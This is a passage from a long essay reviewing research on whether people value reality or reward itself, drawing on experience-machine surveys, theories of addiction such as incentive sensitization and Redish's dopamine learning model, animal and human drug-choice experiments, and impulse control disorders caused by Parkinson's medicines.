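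Only 24 students answered each version, so the 54% and the 50% differ by one person, and the true figure for Monaco could plausibly lie between 30% and 70%. De Brigard also did not ask any of his students Nozick's original question. Even so, it is hard to believe that people care about reality above all if half of them would turn down a real life of wealth in Monaco.

The result doesn't support the idea that people want the reward signal either. The students who turned down Monaco gave up reality, and very probably a good deal of pleasure, to keep the life they knew. Philosophers who want to isolate the value of reality treat this attachment as a bias to remove. But it is part of what people want, because attachments to a particular home, job or group of friends are learned values.

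Weijers tried to write a version of the thought experiment that favored neither side. In it, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students what would be best for the stranger, and 55% picked the machine.

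That is about 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's original offer. Weijers's workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), divide the difference into three steps. A cleaner description of the offer adds 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself adds 12, and giving the stranger a history in both worlds adds another 12. Only the last step tests status quo bias directly, so less than a third of the shift is direct evidence for it. Löhr also describes people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter. Weijers assumed that people judge more rationally on a stranger's behalf, but they may also just not share the stranger's attachments, as when a mother who would never leave her own children knows nothing about the stranger's children.

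### Real friends and simulated ones

Much of what people would lose by switching lives is their relationships with other people. In a scenario that Weijers calls the Trip to Reality, a philosopher leaves the machine and discovers that most friends and relatives either never existed or are in machines themselves. The philosopher's father is there, but he is not really the man the philosopher knows as Dad. Weijers found that far more people choose the machine in this case than in Nozick's.

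His workshop study tested relationships separately. He asked 140 American adults to consider permanently entering a machine that works perfectly and supplies enhanced versions of their favorite people, but no real people. Considering only what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. In a second version, which 101 people answered, all their family, friends and dependents had already decided to enter their own machines and would be out of reach either way, and 68% said they should accept.

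Both groups would have met the same convincing copies inside the machine, but the second group no longer had anyone outside to stay for. Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The result fits Anna's insistence on her actual friends, because people who wanted only the experience of friendship could have had it in either version. But the second version also makes real life lonelier and less pleasant, so someone who cared only about pleasure would have more reason to choose the machine too. Hearing that everyone they trust had accepted may also have reassured participants that the machine was safe. A desire for pleasure does not readily explain why 32% would stay behind in a world without anyone they love, though distrust of the machine might.

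Weijers also compared the people who accepted the first version with those who refused. Those who had felt more depressed in the past week or were more interested in virtual reality were more inclined to accept. He examined many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so these associations are only leads for further research.

### When both lives are equally pleasant

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, defends Nozick's original reading. A person can value reality and still think that a thrilling life in the machine is better than a dull one outside it. If most people choose the machine, that may only mean that they value pleasure a great deal. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more students preferred the machine to prison than to Monaco.

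Rowland therefore rewrote the case of the stranger so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people who answered online, 73 said the stranger should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had asked for explanations, though, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A stronger objection is that choosing the real life meant giving up no pleasure, so even someone who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters could choose it in case they were wrong. Rowland's result therefore cannot show how much pleasure people would give up for reality. But someone who wanted only the reward signal would have no reason to prefer the real life, so the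 result does count against the idea that people want only that signal. Because the participants were judging what was best for a stranger, the result is better evidence of what they endorse than of what they would do.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people answering these questions are calculating pay-offs and trade-offs rather than reporting direct intuitions about what is valuable. This would help explain why the share of people choosing the machine ranges from under 10% in Rowland's survey to 87% when the alternative is prison. Stevenson also criticizes the earlier surveys for offering only two answers, with no way to say that the choice was hard. An experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, uses money to measure the trade-off more finely. Participants decide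 whether someone else should get an original object or a fake plus a sum such as $7 or $50. The researchers then compare these choices with the participants' answers to Nozick's question.

### Pleasure without a world

Accepting Nozick's machine is poor evidence that someone wants only pleasure, because they might enter it to pursue beauty or philosophy, as Inglis (2021) points out in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*. Inglis's alternative is a machine attached to every sentient being that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no imagined events. This is much closer to wireheading. When Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, only 5.3% said yes.

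At face value, this is the clearest survey result against the idea that people want the reward signal itself. But the question was about everyone's future, and participants may have answered it as a moral question about humanity rather than a question about what they would enjoy. They may also have imagined being bored, which constant pleasure rules out, or found a heroin-like existence disgusting. If Inglis had offered them one evening in the machine, many more might have agreed. Nozick did not object to temporary visits to his machine. Hindriks and Douven found that 53% would take their pill, which suggests that people accept direct pleasure much more readily as an addition to their lives than as a replacement for them, although the two studies asked different people different questions.

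### Feelings about an imagined machine

Everyone who answered these surveys did so outside the machine, with their reward circuitry working as usual. According to Weijers, the brain forms a gut reaction to an imagined case by matching it to similar past experiences, simulating what might happen next, and producing a feeling about the outcome, partly through what he calls the reward center. Someone who has watched many computers crash will therefore feel uneasy about the machine, even if the scenario stipulates that it works perfectly.

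Suppose a father considers Nozick's offer and pictures his daughter waiting for him at the school gate. The thought is painful, so he refuses. Inside the machine he would forget the choice and feel wonderful, but he doesn't feel that pleasure while he is deciding. In temporal-difference learning terms, he acts on his current estimates of what each option is worth, which he learned from years of life without the machine. Nozick told readers to ignore the "few moments of distress" before plugging in, but the father already feels distress while deciding, and being told to ignore it doesn't stop him from feeling it.

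The father's refusal may therefore come entirely from his reward circuitry. The philosopher Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all other desires, so that even refusing the machine results from pursuing pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who refuse are choosing the less pleasant option, so Silverstein has to suppose an unconscious desire for pleasure behind a conscious choice against it. Silverstein may still be right about the origin of the father's desire, since years of rewarding moments presumably helped attach him to his daughter. But the father now wants to be with her. If he wanted only the pleasure of her company, the machine would give him more of it.

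These surveys measure what people want before they have tried the machine, not how a month inside would change those wants. The experience of Portenoy's patient with her electrode suggests that the change could be large. Existing virtual worlds are only a partial guide. De Brigard points to Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfillment in simulated experiences, but those users meet other real people there and return to their offline lives when they log out.

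## Addiction

Drugs act on the reward system without surgery, and far more people have tried them than have had electrodes implanted. Unlike people surveyed about an imagined machine, people who take drugs have had the reward many times, so researchers can observe how it has changed what they want.

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people first take a drug because it feels good and later keep taking it because stopping feels bad. Robinson and Berridge point out that this doesn't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which gives no great pleasure, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. They add that it also doesn't explain why many people get through withdrawal in a treatment program, go home, and relapse months or years later.

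### Incentive sensitization

Robinson and Berridge proposed their own explanation, incentive-sensitization theory, in 1993. The theory builds on the fact that when an animal takes the same drug repeatedly, some of the drug's effects weaken (tolerance) while others grow stronger (sensitization). If a rat receives amphetamine on and off, over time it becomes more restless after a dose, and each dose releases more dopamine in its striatum. How easily an individual becomes sensitized varies greatly with genes, sex, hormones, past stress and other factors. Sensitization can last for years without another dose.

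If dopamine produces wanting, the extra dopamine makes a sensitized user want the drug more, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. If dopamine produced pleasure, the user would enjoy the drug more and could make do with less, which is not how people usually describe addiction.

This wanting becomes attached to the particular drug and to whatever usually accompanies it, such as a pipe or a street corner. The dopamine system overreacts to these cues, especially in places where the person has learned to expect the drug, but it isn't overactive all the time. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically begin to crave a cigarette only as a long flight nears its destination. Stress and excitement make the reaction stronger. A woman who stopped using cocaine a year ago may therefore feel an intense urge when she runs into her old dealer after a bad day at work, even though she is not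 in withdrawal and doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much.

### Evidence that wanting and liking separate

The theory depends on wanting and liking being separate, and the best evidence that they are comes from animals with almost no dopamine. The rats that stopped seeking food but still licked their lips at sugar had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in their striatum. Robinson and Berridge report that these rats could also learn to dislike the taste, and then gaped at it instead. Their reactions to the taste could therefore still change with experience, unlike a fixed reflex.

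*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes mice that are genetically unable to make dopamine. These mice would starve surrounded by tasty food, even though they climb the walls of their cages without difficulty, so poor movement doesn't explain why they fail to feed themselves. When researchers help them to eat, they consume normal amounts and prefer sugar to blander options. A daily dose of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, gets them feeding again.

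In human studies, suppressing dopamine has reduced how much people want rewards, including drugs, without reducing how much they like them. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and Robinson and Berridge report that patients who had become apathetic about rewards still gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

In a laboratory study by the psychologist Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of intravenous cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any feeling of pleasure or arousal, or any measurable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons delivered placebo and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Another team found that opioid users would also work for a dose of morphine that they believed was placebo, although they would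 not work for an actual placebo.

Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. Alternatively, the dose may have caused a faint pleasure that the participants failed to notice or report. Either way, Fischman's participants did not know they had made a choice and were not pressing for a feeling they knew about, whereas Boris goes to dinner parties because he knows they make him feel good.

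An animal can even want something painful. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever rats came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Ordinary rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge think it may be possible, in a few extreme addictions, for people to want something they do not like at all.

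More commonly, people who become addicted keep liking the drug. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. This is consistent with the theory, which requires only that wanting increase more than liking.

Surveys are weaker evidence. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, recruited 749 people through social media and a Hungarian news site. They asked participants to imagine, for example, sitting in front of their favorite drink, and to rate how good they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. The willpower ratings rose with the severity of the problem, but the pleasure ratings did not. However, under any theory of addiction, someone who cannot control a habit will report needing willpower.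 File and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which both wanting and liking rose with dependence on amphetamine. The separation of wanting from liking is very well established in rodents. The human evidence also supports it but is thinner and less consistent.

### Withdrawal, habit and self-control

Other researchers explain addiction as an escape from distress. According to opponent-process theory, each dose sets off a pleasant process and then an unpleasant one that brings the body back into balance. With repeated use the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer, until the user needs the drug just to feel normal.

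Many people who use opioids or alcohol do so to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept this motive but doubt that it is the main problem, because people relapse long after the distress has gone. One study of heavy cocaine users found only modest symptoms after they stopped, and no lasting disturbance of mood during 28 days of observation. However, the neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, cites evidence that the emotional crash after a dose is an important reason for taking the next one. He also notes the success of methadone for heroin addiction and nicotine patches for smoking. Both treatments probably work partly by relieving withdrawal.

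A different theory treats addiction as a habit. Psychologists test for habits by making the reward unappealing and seeing whether the behavior continues. For example, an experimenter might train a rat to press a lever for cheese, then make the rat averse to cheese by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. The rat will stop if it was pressing to get cheese, but will carry on if it was pressing out of habit, because it no longer takes the cheese into account. Rats tend to shift toward habitual pressing with long training, and Redish reports that several studies suggest cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol push behavior toward habit.

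Some relapses fit this well. Robinson and Berridge quote a man who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Such automatic behavior cannot explain a heroin user who has to raise money, find a new dealer and negotiate a price. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, also observe that human studies have not convincingly shown habit taking over from goal-directed control. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* reports that cocaine users in laboratory studies consider what they will get, and are less willing to give up money for the drug when they expect a weaker dose.

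The third rival explanation of addiction is weakened self-control, which Robinson and Berridge have long accepted in part. Drugs may impair the frontal areas of the cortex that restrain urges, so users become less able to resist the drug just as they come to want it more. Robinson and Berridge still regard the urge as the primary problem.

Self-control can also fail without brain damage. The learning model described earlier discounts future rewards by a constant fraction per step. Redish explains that people and animals instead discount hyperbolically, so a reward of size r after a delay of d days is worth r/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose a smoker with k = 1 values a cigarette at 6 and the benefit of skipping it, which arrives two days later, at 10. A week beforehand, the cigarette is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and skipping it is worth 10/10 = 1, so the smoker sincerely plans to skip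 it. Once the cigarette is in hand, it is worth 6 and skipping it is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the smoker smokes it. Constant discounting never produces this reversal, because any added delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

People with addictions discount the future especially steeply. Some treatments therefore have them imagine specific future events in detail, which makes them more patient and has reduced drug use in recent trials.

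These explanations are compatible, and two people who smoke a pack a day may need different ones. Redish and his colleagues have argued that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, including mistakes such as a teenager's belief that smoking will make him attractive to girls.

### A surge that learning cannot predict away

The mouse in the earlier example stopped learning once its reward prediction error for the cheese reached zero. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish asked what would happen if a drug kept the error from reaching zero. Cocaine raises dopamine by a direct chemical effect, whether or not the user expects it. If dopamine carries the error, the brain will treat every dose as better than expected.

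In the notation used for the mouse, his rule for the error is

δ = max{r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D}

where D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes chemically. Taking the larger of the two quantities is essential. If D were simply added to the error, the value of the cue would rise until it had absorbed the surge, and learning would stop at r + D, as it would for a slightly bigger piece of cheese. Under Redish's rule the error can never fall below D, so the value keeps rising.

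Redish ran simulations with r = 1 and D = 0.025, a surge one-fortieth the size of the ordinary reward. The table is based on those numbers, the learning rate from the cheese example (α = 0.5), and the assumption that nothing of value follows the dose.

| Number of times received | Value of the cue for cheese | Error at the drug | Value of the cue for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.025 | 0.51 |
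| 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.025 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 7.18 |

For the first few doses, the drug and the cheese are almost indistinguishable. From the seventh dose on, the error stays at 0.025 and each dose adds 0.0125 to the value of the cue. By the 86th dose, the learner values the drug's cue more than the cue for a meal worth 2, although the drug's ordinary reward is still only 1.

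With experience, Redish's simulated user therefore became more likely to choose the drug, and when prices rose, it cut back less on the drug than on natural rewards. It could still choose an alternative reward if that reward was large enough. The model works without sensitization, because D stays the same throughout. Redish considers the model's values closer to wanting than to liking, because they guide choices and do not represent pleasure.

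He thought it highly unlikely that the values in a real brain rise without limit. In another version of the simulation, where dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the behavior was similar.

Experiments have since given the model mixed support. It predicts two surges of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug, and researchers have found both in animals, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. Marks and colleagues tested another prediction, that a lever delivering cocaine gains value with every dose. They taught rats to press two levers for equal doses, then removed one lever and made the other deliver smaller doses. The rats' behavior did not fit the prediction. Redish suggests that most animals are trying to keep the drug in their bodies at a steady level, much as Stein and Ray's rats kept their stimulation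 within a range, and that addiction is different.

The most interesting test used blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue when another cue already predicts the reward. If a drug always produces a prediction error, it should prevent blocking. The first such test with a drug found normal blocking. Jaffe and colleagues then tested nicotine in individual rats. Most showed normal blocking, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, even though they showed it with food. The model predicts this lack of blocking, but it appeared in only a minority of the rats. The result would be more convincing if other laboratories had found the same subgroup with other drugs.

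The model also does not easily explain addictions that involve no drug. *Disordered gambling* objects that the model implies only drugs can be addictive, since a slot machine cannot add D chemically. Redish now explains gambling addiction by other faults in learning, such as when a gambler treats a loss as a different kind of situation instead of as evidence against betting.

### Who becomes addicted and who stops

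Most people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted to it. Robinson and Berridge put the addiction rate at 25 to 40% among people who try heroin, and report that fewer than 4% of people who receive opioids from doctors for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop without treatment by their thirties or forties.

These figures bear on Turner's argument that people would get implants if they cared only about inner reward. Unlike an implant, heroin doesn't require surgery or $100,000. Its serious dangers give anyone a reason to avoid it, but everyone counted in the 25 to 40% figure had accepted the risk at least once. Most of them felt the reward and still did not become addicted. Evidently a person's other wants can often outweigh what the drug has reinforced, at least while use is light.

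Some researchers conclude from such recoveries that addiction is a matter of choice. *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"* (Lewis, 2011) reviews a book in which the psychologist Gene Heyman argues that addiction is a choice and not a disease. Robinson and Berridge reply that the people who quit unaided may never have become strongly sensitized. That may be true, but it is hard to test in people who quit long before any researcher examined them. Experiments that offer users an alternative to the drug are more informative, because the researchers control what the alternative is and what users must do or give up to get it.

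### Choosing something else

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats sampled both levers each day before choosing. Ninety-four percent of them preferred the saccharin.

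Lenoir and her team then tried to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. Neither change made the rats prefer cocaine. They also gave 11 rats access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and the rats' daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. None of the 11 came to prefer cocaine when saccharin became available.

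Social contact can compete with drugs too. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) describes experiments by Marco Venniro and colleagues in which rats could press a lever for a drug or open a door to another rat. They opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. The choice also affected later craving. Rats that had lost access to methamphetamine pressed much more for it after 15 days than after one day, but rats that had stopped taking it because they chose social contact did not. The team's paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), reports that rats preferred social contact regardless of the type of drug, the dose or how addicted they seemed, although delaying the contact weakened its effect.

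Alcohol produced the opposite result. Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022), in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to a short visit with a cagemate. Rats that had lived alone for weeks worked harder for company than other rats did, but they too chose alcohol about 96% of the time. The animals kept choosing alcohol even when it took 10 to 16 times as many presses as company. The same laboratory had earlier found that only about 15% of Wistar rats choose alcohol over saccharin.

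*Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys chose between cocaine and their only source of food. Over eight days they chose cocaine almost every time and lost 6 to 10% of their body weight.

Rats' measured preference for cocaine also depends on the test. Redish notes that when each successive dose requires more presses than the last, rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin, although the same rats choose saccharin when offered both. A minority still choose cocaine, and these rats will cross an electrified floor to get it. According to *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, changing the effort required, the dose or the timing can turn a preference for sugar into a preference for cocaine. The strong preference for saccharin in Lenoir's rats was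 therefore found under one set of conditions, and it does not show that cocaine is a weak reward.

Experiments with people are small but fairly consistent. Hart (2000), in *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*, offered six experienced cocaine smokers five choices per session between a dose of cocaine and a $5 voucher. They chose cocaine more often when the dose was larger, and less often when the voucher was for cash rather than merchandise. In *Development of a translational model to screen medications*, eight people with cocaine use disorder worked for intravenous cocaine or for one cent, $1 or $3, and their choices varied with both the dose and the amount of money. *Effect of experimental analogs of contingency management treatment on cocaine seeking behavior* reports that 15 dependent users chose less cocaine when the alternative was $3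 than when it was $1.

Even $3 can affect the choices of someone with a cocaine addiction. But choosing money doesn't necessarily mean giving up the drug, because the money can buy it later. That may be one reason cash worked better than merchandise. The participants were also offered small, measured doses in a laboratory, far from the people and places that usually trigger their craving. Still, clinics successfully use the same principle by rewarding patients with vouchers for staying off drugs, though not every patient responds.

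None of this rules out compulsion in addiction. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation, which makes people dream of food and find it nearly irresistible, although a starving person could still refuse a given meal. They agree that addiction is unlike Aristotle's example of compulsion, in which a person is carried off by the wind and contributes nothing to the movement. In their view, the compulsion in addiction distorts choice, so a user can respond to prices and threats and still be compelled.

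The number of temptations matters as much as their strength. Suppose a former user has ten urges a day and a 99% chance of resisting each one. If the urges are independent, the chance of getting through a month without a lapse is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An observer who saw only a few of these decisions would think the person had excellent self-control.

### The unwilling addict

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. This addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain from taking it, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt argues that when the addict takes the drug anyway, he does so against his own will. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded.

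A willing addict and an unwilling addict could have identical dopamine systems. In both, the circuitry reinforced taking the drug, and both pursue it, but only the willing addict endorses what he does. The unwilling addict's behavior is aligned with his reward circuitry, while his considered values conflict with both the behavior and the circuitry.

His behavior alone would not reveal the conflict. Economists measure how much someone wants a thing by how much they will sacrifice for it, and a user who would give up anything for heroin scores very high. So does Kerri Strug, a gymnast Redish mentions, who vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics. People admire her for it, presumably because they believe she would stand by the choice.

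An unwilling addict's reward system may contribute to his desire to quit as well as his desire for the drug, so it is too simple to describe the conflict as one between the person and his reward system. He may want to quit because he loves his children and is ashamed of missing work, and attachment and shame also draw on innate drives. If Byrnes is right that every desire comes directly or indirectly from innate rewards, the circuitry helped produce both desires. The hyperbolic smoker can be in conflict with only one set of values, because he makes opposite choices about the same cigarette and the same benefits depending on how near they are.

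Another interpretation puts the fault in the signal. The dopamine system evolved to respond to things like food, which it normally detects through the senses. Drugs bypass the senses and "act directly on the brain", as the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz puts it in a quotation published by the podcast Hear This Idea (2020). On this view, a cocaine user resembles a driver who correctly reads a fuel gauge that is stuck on full.

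In Redish's model, a simulated user who has taken 100 doses prefers a drug that provides a reward of 1 to a meal that provides 2. He is following the prediction error and collecting less reward as a result. If being aligned means living in a way that earns a lot of reward, this user is badly misaligned, because the signal that trains his behavior no longer tracks reward as it should. That conclusion depends on where the drug acts. Heroin also activates the opioid receptors involved in pleasure, so the circuitry may register each dose as a large reward. A heroin user could then be earning plenty of reward while ruining everything else he cares about.

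Calling the signal corrupted also requires a standard for what it should indicate, and other rewards besides drugs fail to meet that standard. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that sweet taste receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, and that modern sweetened food produces an abnormally strong reward signal. Saccharin activates those receptors without supplying calories, so the rats that chose it over cocaine were choosing one misleading signal over another.

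## Medicines that change the reward signal

Some prescription medicines act on the reward systems of people who were not seeking a high. Someone who takes up cocaine usually wants its effects, so it is hard to separate what the drug changed from what the person already wanted. A patient who starts treatment for Parkinson's disease at 60 wants to walk properly and hold a cup steady. He already has a marriage, friends, moral opinions and plans for retirement, and his doctors can observe whether these change when the treatment alters his dopamine signalling.

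### Gambling, shopping, eating and sex

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with levodopa (L-dopa), which replaces lost dopamine, and with dopamine agonists, such as ropinirole, which imitate it. According to Robinson and Berridge, the agonists directly stimulate D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. That stimulation continues whether events have just gone better or worse than expected. An agonist might therefore keep stimulating the receptors during the dip in dopamine that normally follows a missed reward, so that a patient at a slot machine learns less from losing than from winning.

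This idea explains gambling better than binge eating, which involves no obvious disappointment. Robinson and Berridge favor sensitization as the explanation. In one brain-imaging study, patients with and without compulsive behaviors took levodopa and looked at images related to those behaviors. The patients with compulsive behaviors released more dopamine in the striatum than the others did.

Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues examined 3,090 patients for four impulse control disorders, in which a person repeatedly gives in to harmful urges. Penn Medicine, Weintraub's institution, reports that 17.1% of patients taking an agonist had at least one of these disorders, compared with 6.9% of patients not taking one. MDedge gives the rates for each disorder from a conference presentation of the study.

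| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behavior | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

More than four in five patients on an agonist had no impulse control disorder when Weintraub's team examined them. Doctors had chosen who received an agonist, so the comparison leaves some doubt about cause. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with rates of 15.4% with an agonist and 6.9% without one. Age at diagnosis made only a minor difference in that study, and sex and other medicines made none.

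Following patients over time gives much higher figures, because many who are unaffected at one visit develop a disorder later. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) describes 411 French patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. Among those without a disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of patients who never took an agonist. The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 4 of the 94 new cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 30%, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. But higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, as one would expect if the drug causes them. Levodopa raises dopamine but showed no strong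 link to the disorders, so the way a medicine stimulates the receptors seems to matter.

The rates also depend on how strictly researchers define a disorder. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports on 103 patients who had not yet taken any medicine. Eighteen screened positive for at least one disorder, about the same proportion as among healthy people, but none met the full diagnostic criteria. Some of the milder cases in treated patients would presumably have occurred without treatment.

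### When patients stop the drug

A dopamine agonist might cause urges to gamble or shop only by making cues more tempting while it is in the body. In that case, the urges should fade within days of the last dose. If the drug has also trained new wants over months of rewarded gambling or shopping, some of those wants should remain after it has left the body.

Corvol found that the disorders resolved progressively after patients stopped the agonist. Gradual recovery suggests some learning had taken place, but patients were interviewed only once a year, so a recovery that took a week could look the same as one that took six months. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017), an earlier analysis of the same French cohort, found that disorders remained common even among patients who had cut their daily dose by more than half. Among those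 who had stopped altogether, the excess over people who had never taken an agonist was no longer statistically significant.

Smaller studies also found that most patients recover. Mamikonyan's *Long-term follow-up of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports on 12 patients who stopped the agonist or sharply reduced it, some of whom took more levodopa instead. All 12 said they had improved, and 10 no longer met the criteria for a disorder. *Long term follow-up of Parkinson's disease patients with impulse control disorders (2010)* describes 22 patients on reduced doses, of whom 16 had recovered after an average of 43 months. Most of the 22 had also received antipsychotics or antidepressants, so the lower dose may not fully explain the recoveries.

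In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues report that 54% of their 78 affected patients still had a disorder after more than four years, and they suggest regarding the condition as chronic. This seems to contradict the results above, but the decision to withdraw the agonist came up for only 19% of these patients, so the study provides little evidence about what happens without the drug. One reason to keep the drug is that the affected patients more often became stiffer and slower after changes to their treatment.

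Some urges continue after a patient stops taking the suspected medicine. For *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine patients in London who had developed hypersexuality, a marked increase in sexual urges or behavior, after their disease began. Four had stopped the medicine they or their doctors blamed, and all four still reported hypersexuality at the interview, although one patient's report conflicted with the clinic notes. All four were still taking levodopa, so their cases don't show what a person would want without any dopamine medicine.

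### Taking too much of one's own medicine

In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, patients become addicted to their Parkinson's medicine. They take more than they need to control their movements, often even though it causes severe involuntary writhing, and may hoard tablets or visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* gives estimates of the syndrome's frequency from 2.2% to 10.4%. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* cites 15 cases among 364 patients at a British clinic and 7 among 202 at an Italian one. These two counts may be too high because both clinics were specialist centers, which tend to see difficult cases, or too low because patients conceal the habit.

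Unlike patients who gamble, patients with this syndrome control their own dose, much as B-19 controlled his button. When a dose wears off, they may become anxious, low or frightened as well as stiff, and *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* reports that they justify the extra tablets as a way to avoid this.

Relief from these symptoms is part of the explanation, but Robinson and Berridge cite later studies in which patients still wanted levodopa just after taking it, or wanted it even more. These patients did not necessarily like it more than other people with Parkinson's disease did. In a brain-imaging study, patients who released more dopamine after a dose also reported more compulsive wanting, but not more liking.

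*True vignettes*, a neurologist's collection of cases, describes a writer who took an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 milligrams of levodopa a day. He kept bottles of water three feet apart throughout his living room, with a small pile of tablets beside each. He would walk to a bottle, feel that he might freeze, and swallow two or three more tablets. Another man with the syndrome later became paralyzed in all four limbs by a separate nerve disease. He still demanded as many tablets as he could get and said they made him feel looser, though he could not move.

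Many of these patients seem to want the tablets out of proportion to any pleasure, unlike Boris, who goes to dinners for the feeling and would get it. The tablets are things in the world that the patients have learned to value, like the writer's bottles of water, so wanting them is different from wanting the reward signal itself.

### What patients kept and what they endorsed

The interviews by Tayim and colleagues, which lasted between two and nearly four hours, give the best picture of what else changed. The biggest changes were in what patients thought about and how they spent their time. One man spent six hours a day in bath houses and saunas, began to ignore his best friends, and his work suffered. Another stayed at home because he was always thinking about sex. Most patients were in relationships, and most reported damage to those relationships, including infidelity, neglect and quarrels.

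Some patients kept their older commitments. One man believed that sex should be part of a healthy relationship between husband and wife, and he tried to abstain because his behavior made his wife unhappy. A woman who masturbated up to ten times a day was still ashamed of it because her upbringing had taught her it was dirty. She also said it left her unsatisfied and wanting more. A third patient did "not necessarily" want to lose her heightened desire, but she had arranged counselling to repair communication with her husband. In each case, the drug seems to have added a powerful desire while the patient still cared about the same things as before.

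Other patients approved of the change. Six of the nine said their hypersexuality was consistent with their personal values. One regretted not having had more sex earlier in life. A 67-year-old man, who described his marriage until then as "boringly straight", undressed in the garden one day. He and his wife have since visited several nude beaches, which he considers harmless. But he had to fight with himself before entering a massage parlor, and he dreaded meeting a friend on his way out of a naturist club. When he tried to come off ropinirole, his Parkinson's symptoms became unbearable, and he said he would accept the hypersexuality to get the drug back.

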